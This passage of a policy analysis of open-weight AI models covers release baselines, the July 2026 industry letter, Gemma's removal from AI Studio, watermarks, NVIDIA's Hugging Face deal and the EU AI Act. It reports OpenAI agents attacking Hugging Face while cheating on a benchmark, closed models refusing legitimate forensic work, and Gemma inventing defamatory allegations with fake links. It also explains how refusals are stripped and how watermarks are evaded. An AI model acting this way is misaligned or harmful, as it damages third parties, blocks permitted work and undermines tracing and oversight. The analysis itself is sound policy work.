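If each company compares its model with the previous release, all four models pass. With 1,000 attempts a year, successes rise from 50 to 170, although no company has broken the rule. If the companies instead compared their models with the fixed starting point of 5%, only Model A would pass.

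Developers might not even notice the individual steps. On the 320-question test suggested earlier for Mistral, a rise from 5% to 8% is within the margin of error, which is about 3.8 points if the two results are independent. Model A's developer could therefore honestly report finding no clear increase. The same test would easily detect the total rise from 5% to 17%, for which the margin is about 4.8 points.

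A fixed baseline has its own problems. By the time Model D is ready, anyone can download Model C, so withholding D would leave the success rate at 14% rather than return it to 5%. Attributing the whole 12-point increase to D would make the amount its developer can prevent look four times as large as it is. Someone also has to choose the starting date, and an old baseline can become misleading as defences improve.

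Comparing a model with the previous release is therefore the right way to estimate what a single decision changes, but it doesn't measure how dangerous open models have become. A government or a group of developers that wants to limit the total danger needs a fixed limit, and the simplest is a ceiling on the success rate itself. With a ceiling of 10%, Model A could be released and the other three couldn't, and nobody would have to argue about the starting date.

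Comparing each model only with the last one released also hides how one release makes the next easier to justify. If Model B's developer holds it back, Model C has to be compared with Model A. That rise is 6 points, which is too much under the 5-point rule, and Model D fails with a rise of 9. B's release seemed to add only 3 points, but it also allowed C and D to pass.

### When one developer's restraint matters

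This chain ends only if later developers follow the rule. Opponents of restraint usually argue that later developers won't, so a careful company would lose its customers and the public would still get an equally dangerous model from someone else.

Even then, withholding a model delays the harm. In the example, Model B would lead to 30 additional successes a year. If C's developer publishes six months later regardless, withholding B prevents about 15 successes. That is trivial if the task is writing spam but very important if it is shutting down hospitals. Defenders can also use the six months to prepare. But people who would have used B for good purposes also have to wait, so delay makes the most sense for models that could do great harm and whose benefits would lose little value by coming later.

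Withholding a model does more good when developers can rely on one another to do the same. Suppose a company thinks each of the other developers able to build a similar model has a 90% chance of withholding it, independently of the rest. With five other developers, the chance that they all hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and with 20 it falls to 12%. An agreement to hold back is therefore most likely to work for the most capable models, which few companies can build, and soon after a dangerous ability first appears.

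It would also be easy to check whether a company had kept its promise not to publish weights, because a public release can't be secret. But the others would find out only after the release. They could then punish the company, for example by refusing to do business with it, but they couldn't withdraw its model. Such an agreement would work better if every developer had to pass the same outside tests before release.

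Google, NVIDIA and Mistral could do little by themselves to limit hacking with open-weight models. AISI and CAISI found the strongest open-weight hacking abilities in Chinese models, so if all three companies stopped releasing weights, attackers would still have GLM-5.2 and its successors. A useful agreement would have to include Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or the government that regulates them. Reducing other harms would require cooperation from organisations other than model developers. For example, Kapoor and colleagues point out that reducing fake sexual images would take cooperation with social media companies and sites that share customised image models.

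### The July 2026 letter

These questions became urgent in Washington in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says Kimi K3's debut shocked Silicon Valley because the model came close to American frontier performance. Some US officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, 25 companies including NVIDIA and Microsoft signed an open letter against restrictions, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Mistral but not Anthropic or MiniMax.

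Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues against prohibiting open weights, because defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. The signatories also think relying only on closed models is unsafe, because those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and a few providers become single points of failure. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, where many people can find and fix faults, and calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms".

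The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Programmers can read source code, find a flaw and publish a correction, which users have good reason to install. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way, and a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version. Openness does help people discover that a model's safeguards are weak, but it does not let them fix every copy.

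Waiting for demonstrated harm is a bigger problem, because by then the developer can't recall the model.

Although Mistral is a French company, it signed a letter about American leadership because the letter's case for customer control matches its own case for independence from foreign suppliers. The letter presents this control as a source of American sovereignty, but Mistral's European customers can use it to depend less on America. Mistral's preview of Large 4 also fits the argument about defence, because it gave security experts a head start.

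Three days after the letter, NVIDIA went further and launched an Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". NVIDIA accepts that people can weaken a model's safeguards, but says such risks "are not unique to open systems". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that companies' positions tend to match how they make money. That fits NVIDIA, which sells chips, and Anthropic, which sells access to models nobody else has. Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain this way, though they lose little by opposing a ban.

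### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thinks that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not address misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

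Amodei asks for three narrower measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developer intended. They would apply to both open and closed models but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks testing has to be global to work, and suggests that China might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own interest in preventing biological attacks with AI.

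He and the letter's signatories agree that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and both want targeted rules on distillation instead of broad ones. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with "misappropriation", but they accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

They disagree about whether openness favours defence. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In his main example, from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

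That demand is reasonable for assessing what a model can do, but tests can't fully determine whether a release adds risk. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps novices with a biological task, but not how quickly hospitals will install security updates or how many criminals will use the model. Amodei also doesn't say in the statement what result should stop a release, or whether testers should compare a model with the previous release or with a fixed limit. If regulators chose the comparison with the previous release, all four models in the example above could pass mandatory testing.

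### What open models do for defenders and researchers

The best evidence for the defensive benefit comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI agents to work out what the attackers had done, which passwords and keys they had touched, and which actions were decoys.

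Hugging Face first tried closed models, which refused much of this work because it involved sending real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and estimated that the AI agents did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

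Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. But it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed provider could deal with the refusals by giving verified investigators a less restricted version of its model. That wouldn't help a company that can't send its data to anyone else, and a company under attack would have little time to apply for access.

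The attackers in this case were closed models in OpenAI's own test. This supports the letter's point that keeping weights private doesn't make a system safe. It is weaker evidence on whether publishing those weights would have been safer, since OpenAI could at least stop its own agents.

The case also shows that having one good open model is useful, but it provides much less evidence that publishing another would be. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and was still good enough to read the logs. Defenders may therefore get much of the benefit from open models that trail the frontier, at least for investigations like this one. A delay would hurt defenders more when they are trying to find unknown flaws before an attacker does, because that may require the most capable model available.

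Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Each can be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and powerful processors, while a small hospital may have neither and will benefit only if someone builds open models into a product it can use. Cisco's open-weight Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities, are a step toward such a product.

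The benefits to research are less dramatic but easier to show. Kapoor and colleagues describe scientists who were simulating how people behave online, including toxic speech. They needed models without safety filters because closed models would have suppressed most of that speech. Some of AISI's safety research also requires access to weights.

Much of this research needs a capable open model but not the newest one, so it only slightly strengthens the case for each further release. Some research depends on the particular model, such as a study of why Gemma 3 refuses less than Gemma 2. Research on how biases pass from training text into a model usually requires the training data as well as the weights.

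## Who can watch or withdraw a published model

A company that offers its model only as a service can see how people use it, block users, change the model and shut it off. Publishing the weights divides these powers among many people. Google can't see most uses of Gemma 3. Other companies can see some of them, but they didn't make the model, and nobody supervises a person who runs a copy at home.

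### Four functions of oversight

Oversight of a model in use has four parts:

- seeing use, or finding out what people ask the model to do and what it does
- stopping a user who misuses the model
- correcting the model so that it no longer has a fault
- withdrawing the model so that people can't use it

| | Seeing use | Stopping a user | Correcting the model | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
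| Developer | Only on its own service | Only on its own service | Can publish a new version, but can't change existing copies | Can end its own service and take down its download pages |
| Download host, such as Hugging Face | Sees downloads, not use | Can close an account, but can't disable a copy | No, though it can add a warning | Can remove the files from its own site |
| Company that runs the model for others | Yes, for its customers | Yes, for its customers | Yes, for the copy it runs | Yes, on its own service |
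| Application maker | Yes, inside the application | Yes, inside the application | Can change instructions and filters, and also the weights if it runs its own copy | Yes, from the application |
| Private user | Own use only | Nobody else to stop | Yes, for the user's own copy | Can delete the user's own copy |

A company that hosts the model for others has the control most like a closed developer's. Amazon, for example, can check customers' identities before giving them access to Mistral Large 3, and can replace a faulty version for all of them at once. But a fraudster who loses an account there can try another host, or run a model as small as Gemma 3 27B at home.

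Dividing the functions also means that whoever notices a fault often can't fix it. The clinic in the earlier example could switch off its faulty appointment system, but if the fault came from Google's original weights, other clinics using those weights would have it too. They would find out only if someone told Google and Google could reach them. Casper and colleagues mention incident reporting among the non-technical ways to manage such risks, and point out that researchers struggle to learn how people use open models.

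### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had invented a story in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck was accused of child rape and Blackburn publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, replied that such inventions, known as hallucinations, are a familiar problem with language models and that Google was working to reduce them.

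Blackburn (2025) gave a second example in a letter to Google's chief executive dated the next day. When someone asked Gemma whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, it made up an allegation of sexual misconduct from a 1987 election campaign. No one had made such an allegation, and the campaign was in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to news articles as evidence, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn asked Google to explain the answer, remove the defamatory material from Gemma and "shut it down until you can control it".

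She published the letter on Friday 31 October. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models in a browser, according to an Ars Technica report that Slashdot reposted as *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. The timing suggests that the letter prompted the decision, but Google gave a different reason in its announcement, which VentureBeat quotes. Google said that AI Studio was a tool for developers and that other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Gemma remained available through Google's API, which programs use to send requests to its models, and developers could still download the weights.

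Google's reason makes some sense. A person asking questions in a browser is more likely to believe a false answer than a developer running tests is, and Gemma 3 27B had done poorly on short factual questions in Google's own tests. Removing it from AI Studio probably meant that fewer people saw its false answers, but it did not make the model more reliable.

Blackburn made this point in a second letter on 21 November, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She said Google had replied that hallucinations were unavoidable and that withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient response. She objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, on platforms Google doesn't control. She also claimed that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though this is probably the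 number of downloads rather than people. The Next Web (2026) reported that downloads had passed 400 million by April 2026.

She was right that the model was still in circulation, but her remedy has the same problem. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could do that with Gemini but not with Gemma.

Removing the defamatory material would also be difficult. The false story was probably not in the training text, so there may be no record of it to delete. The model produces plausible sentences, and sometimes they are untrue. Google could train a new version to decline questions about Blackburn, but that version would still invent stories about other people. Blackburn pointed out that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. This shows that Google can offer a service that handles the question better, but the same solution may not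 work for downloaded weights, because a service can rely on filters and web searches that users of a private copy may not have.

### Ending a service and recalling a model

Google's models soon returned to AI Studio. Google's API changelog lists two Gemma 4 models as available on both AI Studio and the API from 2 April 2026 (Google, 2026). Google then seems to have stopped hosting the older Gemma 3 family. By about May, users in a forum thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, reported that requests to Gemma 3 returned an error while Gemma 4 still worked. In another thread, *Gemma 3 discontinued*, a user described an email from Google announcing the change. Google's changelog has no entry for this change.

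That user had built a chat application around Gemma 3 and complained that the newer models were too slow. But the user could have downloaded Gemma 3 and run it on a rented server, or found another host. Someone who wants Gemma 3 because it refuses less than Gemma 4 can do the same.

Google therefore ended two services, one used in a browser and one used by programs, but did not recall the model from anyone who had the weights. Recalls of physical products work because the maker can reach many of the buyers and most of them want the fault fixed. Google could try something similar by asking Hugging Face to email every account that accepted Gemma's terms. This would be worth doing for a serious fault, since a hospital using the model would want to know, but it wouldn't reach people who got the files elsewhere.

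### What download hosts can do

Hugging Face can take down a model, restrict who may download it, or close the account that posted it. ModelScope, a similar site from Alibaba, has the same basic powers over its own pages. Neither site can delete a file from someone else's computer or from another site. Google, for example, directs people to Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama for the Gemma 4 weights.

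A takedown can still reduce casual misuse, though it would do little to stop someone willing to spend ten minutes altering a model. Altered models averaged roughly 3,700 downloads each, according to figures the maker of refusal-removal software gave the Financial Times. If a few popular models account for most of those downloads, removing them would affect many people.

Hugging Face has content rules, though it struggles to find all the models that break them. CBS News found thousands of models without refusals there, labeled as such in their descriptions and searchable by anyone, so Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove a model just because it no longer refuses. This policy is defensible because base models have no refusal training either, and Hugging Face's own staff had trouble with refusals when they investigated the July 2026 intrusion.

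The case for removal is stronger when someone has built a model for criminal use. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have found open-weight variants trained for malicious tasks, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But a host can't learn a model's purpose by looking at its weights, and the person who posts it can describe it as harmless. Published evidence of how often hosts remove such models seems scarce, especially for ModelScope.

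Hosts could test models themselves instead of relying on descriptions and complaints. Suppose a short test of refusals takes five minutes on one processor that rents for $2 an hour. Testing all of the roughly three million models on Hugging Face would take

3,000,000 × 5 ÷ 60 = 250,000 processor-hours

and cost $500,000. The real figure would be higher because large models need several processors, but a big company could afford it. A tampering test costs far more. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 processor-hours, and running it on every model would cost about $204 million.

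Even the inexpensive test would leave a host with difficult decisions, because Google's own base models and many models made for research would probably fail it. If only 1% of models failed, people would have to review 30,000 of them.

After removing a model, a host can block exact copies by computing a short fingerprint from the file and checking new uploads against it. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so this catches only unaltered copies. To recognise an altered copy, the host has to compare the models themselves.

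### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets someone identify a model later. Some watermarks are added only while the model generates text. The program that picks each token slightly favours a secret set of tokens, and a detector checks whether a text contains more of them than expected. People who run a model themselves can switch this off, so an open-weight model's watermark has to be in the weights.

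The developer can train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or it can add a faint pattern to the weights. A simplified version of the second method starts by giving each weight a secret sign s, either +1 or −1. The developer then moves the weight by a tiny amount ε in that direction before release. To check a suspect model, the developer computes

average = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)

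Here n is the number of weights, w is a weight before the developer marked it, and w′ is the same weight in the suspect model. For an unaltered copy, the average is exactly ε. For an unrelated model, the differences don't depend on the secret signs, so they mostly cancel out and the average is close to zero.

Small changes from rounding or fine-tuning mostly cancel out too. If they are typically 100 times as large as ε, they shift the average over a billion weights by only about 100ε ÷ √1,000,000,000, or 0.003ε. Merging weakens the mark more, to a quarter of its strength if the marked model makes up a quarter of the merged one. Someone who knows about the mark can also reorder the model's internal units, which leaves its answers the same but puts the weights in the wrong places for the check. Distillation removes the mark completely because the new model has its own weights.

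This fits what Casper and colleagues found in the literature. Some marks of this kind withstand many attempts to remove them, but not distillation or a skilled attack that combines several changes. Marks meant to show up in a model's text are more fragile. They depend on slight preferences for some words over others, which quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning can alter enough to make the mark undetectable. A developer could make the mark stronger, but it would then be easier to notice and might make the model worse.

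### Statistical tests of descent

People can test whether one model was derived from another by checking for similarities that would be very unlikely if developers had trained the two independently. The test doesn't require an identifying mark in the model, so people can use it on models that are already public.

One such test relies on the fact that a model's internal units have no natural order. Two models that start from different random weights end up with their units in different arrangements. If the 212th unit in a suspect model resembles the 212th unit in Gemma 3, and the same is true of thousands of others, the models almost certainly have a common origin. The tester measures the resemblance, shuffles one model's units many times, and measures it again after each shuffle. The probability of getting so close a match by chance is then

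p = (1 + shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + all shuffles)

If none of 9,999 shuffles matches as well as the original order, p is 1 in 10,000.

Comparing two models this way takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole site would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and users may upload thousands of new models each day. Finding only the descendants of Gemma 3 would be easier for Google, since it could compare each upload with a few originals. It would still need a strict standard of proof, because a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 across three million unrelated models would produce about 300 false matches for each original.

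The common modifications affect the two methods differently:

| Modification | Effect on watermarks | Effect on tests of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Can hide marks that appear in the model's text | Usually small, because the rounded weights stay close to the originals |
| Merging | Dilutes the mark with weights that don't have it | Most methods assume a single parent and can't say how much each one contributed |
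| Distillation | Usually removes marks in the weights | Leaves no inherited weights to compare, so testers must compare behaviour |

Distillation is the most serious of these problems, given Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax used it to copy Claude. Researchers recently proposed a test that uses only a model's outputs, which might help. Casper and colleagues also warn that existing tests aren't designed for people who hide a model's origin.

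A successful trace identifies the parent model, but not who altered it or whether the new model is harmful. A host could still use the result to recognise a supposedly original model as a renamed copy of one it has removed, and a developer could use it as evidence of a licence breach. The clinic could use it to judge whether a fault found in Gemma 3 is likely to affect its system.

Proof of training would provide more information, but only with the developer's cooperation. The developer would publish a cryptographic proof that it had followed a certain process, such as leaving out a particular set of documents, without revealing the rest of its data. This would help check claims about filtering. But such proofs require far too much computation for models trained on trillions of tokens, and existing methods can verify only simple facts about the training.

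### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to investors, and up to about $1 billion in shares would go to employees who join NVIDIA, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Hugging Face has 18 million developers on its platform and aims to reach 100 million. If the deal closes, NVIDIA, which publishes its own open models, will control the main site for downloading its competitors' models.

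Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay neutral. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes him as saying the site will support open models "from every model builder" and work with different clouds and chips. He also said that developers wouldn't need NVIDIA's processors to use it.

These promises don't rule out subtler forms of favouritism. Commenters on social media pointed out that NVIDIA could arrange for models on Hugging Face to run fastest on its own chips. Rival chipmakers use the site to test and optimise their products, and may be less willing to rely on it under NVIDIA's ownership. The site's download records also show which models are becoming popular, which is valuable to a company that makes models and sells chips to run them.

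The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report that NDTV republished in October. Two unnamed sources said the questions were part of a broader investigation of NVIDIA that began under President Biden. Officials also want to know whether NVIDIA could use the site to harm rivals, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* NVIDIA declined to comment, and the inquiry may not lead to any action.

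The purchase also matters for safety because NVIDIA would decide which models Hugging Face removes. Huang's quoted promises don't cover those decisions. NVIDIA makes money when people run models, so it has little commercial reason to remove popular ones, including those that never refuse a request. But it also has a valuable reputation to protect and could easily pay for the $500,000 test described above.

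Ownership would also make honest decisions look suspicious. If the site removed an altered Mistral model and kept a similar version of Nemotron, Mistral might suspect that NVIDIA was favouring its own product, even if a reviewer had just missed the Nemotron version. Hugging Face could reduce this suspicion by publishing which models it removes and why, and by letting outsiders hear appeals.

NVIDIA expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, but Huang has since resigned. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on 12 November 2026 that his company would keep fighting for open-source AI. His statement gave no new details about the deal or the company's talks with NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Kress or a permanent successor could take a different view of Huang's promises.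 Competition authorities that want the site to stay neutral could try to make those promises a binding condition of the purchase.

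## What the law requires of open-weight developers

None of the four developers needed government permission to publish its weights in 2025. EU law requires them to disclose some information about their models, and it requires much more when a model is classified as posing systemic risk. US federal law requires very little, although officials have talked about restricting Chinese models. Chinese rules mainly cover services for the public in China, so they affect MiniMax's own products more than the M2 weights.

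### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those rules. Their rough test is that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The EU's Court of Justice could overrule this interpretation, but the Commission will rely on it when enforcing the law.

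The duties fall on the model's provider, usually the company that developed it and first offered it in the EU under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. A developer that uploads weights to a public site is offering the model, so the developer is the provider, not the site. The Act therefore covers MiniMax and NVIDIA as well as Mistral.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Model that meets the open-source conditions | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
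|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

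EU lawmakers justified the open-source exemption by arguing that a developer is already transparent if it publishes the model's weights, design and instructions for use. The weights reveal little about the training data, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

For safety, the exemption removes more than this reasoning suggests. The European Commission's *Article 53* says that documentation for regulators must include how the developer tested the model and the results. An exempt developer doesn't have to prepare this documentation. A regulator might want information such as Google's unpublished scores on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which can't be read from the weights. An exempt developer based outside the EU also doesn't need a representative there, so the Commission has no local contact for a company like MiniMax.

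### Which licences qualify

To get the exemption, a developer must let anyone access, use, modify and share the model without paying. The Commission lets developers require users to credit them or keep the same licence. It also accepts narrow, proportionate safety rules against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as they don't single out particular groups.

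Mistral 3 and M2 should meet the licence conditions, since Apache 2.0 and MIT restrict almost nothing. Mistral also sells help adapting its models, but this doesn't count against it because customers can use the weights without buying anything.

Gemma 3 is a doubtful case. Google's terms forbid all illegal uses and everything on a separate list, and these restrictions are much broader than a narrow safety rule. The Commission also treats compulsory collection of personal data as payment unless it is strictly for security, so the login on Gemma's download page could count as payment if Google receives users' details through it.

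Whether NVIDIA's October 2025 licence qualifies is doubtful for another reason. The Commission wants users to be free to alter a model without restrictions, and the licence's guardrail clause conflicts with that. The later Nemotron licence has no such clause and should qualify.

The exemption therefore gives developers a small reason to drop conditions meant for safety. It probably wasn't why Google and NVIDIA loosened their terms in 2026, because preparing documents costs companies of their size very little.

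MiniMax and Mistral have instead made their newer licences more restrictive. MiniMax M2.5's ban on disparaging people is hard to defend as a proportionate safety measure. Companies that offer Mistral Large 4 as a service need a separate licence, and the Commission lists separate commercial licences for particular uses among the terms that disqualify a model from the AI Act's open-source exemption.

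### Extra time for Gemma 3

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but a developer that had already put a model on the EU market has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed many of the Act's other rules in July 2026, but according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the dates for general-purpose models have not changed.

Google released the main Gemma 3 models in March 2025, so it has the extra two years to comply. MiniMax, Mistral and NVIDIA released M2, Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano after the deadline, so they had to comply at once. Google also doesn't have to retrain Gemma 3 to correct past decisions about data if that is impossible, or recover missing records if that would be a disproportionate burden. Its copyright policy and training summary must disclose and justify any such gap.

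It is less clear whether Mistral's small models also get the 2027 deadline. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as further development of the same model. Mistral made the Ministral 3 family by shrinking Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025, and training the smaller models on another 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Mistral could argue that they are later stages of the older model and so get that deadline. The Commission could reply that the extra training was a new pretraining run. The guidelines set no threshold for how much extra training makes a new model.

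### Estimating training compute

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

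The Commission gives this formula for dense models, with P as the total number of parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, P should be the number of active parameters, because the Commission's more general method counts the operations the model performs. Using total parameters instead would make a large difference. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion in total, would then pass the threshold after only 2.5 trillion tokens.

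Google and NVIDIA published the token counts for their models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | 25 trillion | 4.5 × 10²³ |

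All of these are well below 10²⁵. Gemma 3 1B is also below 10²³, the rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so the duties may not apply to it at all. Gemma 3 4B is so close to that minimum that a more exact parameter count could put it on either side. M2 would have to have been trained on about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵, nearly seven times as many as NVIDIA used for Nano, so it is almost certainly below that threshold.

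Mistral Large 3 could be on either side. With 41 billion active parameters, it would reach 10²⁵ operations at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 41 billion) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

Mistral doesn't seem to have published how many tokens it used to train Large 3. If it used 25 trillion, as NVIDIA did, the training compute would be about 6.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. With 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for one small model in the Commission's examples, it would be 8.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows such estimates to be off by 30%, and compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data also counts toward the total.

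Another way to check is to estimate the training compute from the hardware. Mistral used 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 processors, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If they ran at half that speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, they would need about 78 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. That is a plausible length for a large training run, but Mistral hasn't said how long it took.

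On its legal page, Mistral AI classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. This suggests that Mistral puts the model below the threshold, but it isn't conclusive, because every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model. Mistral could settle the question by publishing the number of operations.

### Does compute track the risk of an open model?

Compute is a convenient measure for a regulator because developers can estimate it before training begins, when few other measures are available. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while its weights are still private, which is the only time it can influence an open release.

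But the danger of an open model depends on what people can do with it after release, which training compute doesn't measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. If the processors ran at half of peak speed, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the compute threshold. Yet the version that OpenAI deliberately modified beat human experts on one test about creating biological threats.

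Distillation widens the gap between a model's capabilities and its counted compute, because a developer doesn't have to count the compute used to create the model it imitates. If MiniMax did copy Claude's skills, as Anthropic alleges, copying them would add far less to MiniMax's compute total than Anthropic used to create them.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. This rule suits open-weight models well, because users can remove the models' refusals.

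The comparison with the most advanced models suits open models less well. The Commission says the bar for "high-impact capabilities" will rise as AI improves, and a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can ask for an exception by showing that the model falls short of that bar. An open model that could help someone make a pathogen might therefore stop counting as a systemic risk once closed models were much better at it, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. Unlike a rising bar, a fixed ceiling would stop small increases in risk from adding up.

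*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that existing rules aren't equipped for models that developers can't recall and users can fine-tune. EU rules partly address this by requiring tests before release, but only for systemic-risk models. Of the models in the four 2025 families, only Mistral Large 3 might qualify.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, with duties for its own version. Under the Commission's general principle, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

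For Gemma 3 27B, a third of the training compute is about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, equivalent to training it on another 4.7 trillion tokens. An H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 425,000 hours to do this, which would cost $850,000 at $2 an hour. Almost nobody who fine-tunes Gemma will therefore become a provider, so the hobbyists and small companies behind most derivative models will avoid a lot of paperwork.

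The compute threshold can also exempt people who make a model more dangerous with little compute. The Financial Times removed the refusals from a Llama model in less than ten minutes. The much longer attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which taught a filtered model about biology, used only about one six-hundredth of the compute that would make the attacker a provider. The Commission could still apply its general principle and decide that a change made with a small amount of compute had significantly altered a model's systemic risk. But the Act's definition of supplying a model requires a commercial activity, so it may not cover someone who posts an altered model as a hobby.

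The rule has an odd effect when the original developer doesn't disclose its training compute. If a modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, and the model isn't a systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10²³ operations. For Mistral Large 3, that is only about 136 billion tokens of further training. If Mistral disclosed that it had trained the model on 25 trillion tokens, the threshold would rise to more than 8 trillion. A company that wants to teach Large 3 a neglected European language could therefore take on legal duties just because Mistral hasn't published its compute figure.

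Those duties would be fairly light. The company would have to document its own changes, publish a summary of the new data and have a copyright policy for it. But if the original were a systemic-risk model, a company whose modification exceeded the threshold would also have to meet the full set of safety duties.

Companies that build applications face separate rules. From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban them from marketing AI systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images, according to Mayer Brown. It also covers video and audio. The ban matters more for open image models than for the four language-model families. A company that built an app on an open image model might have to show that users could not simply switch off its safeguards.

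### The Commission's powers and the Code of Practice

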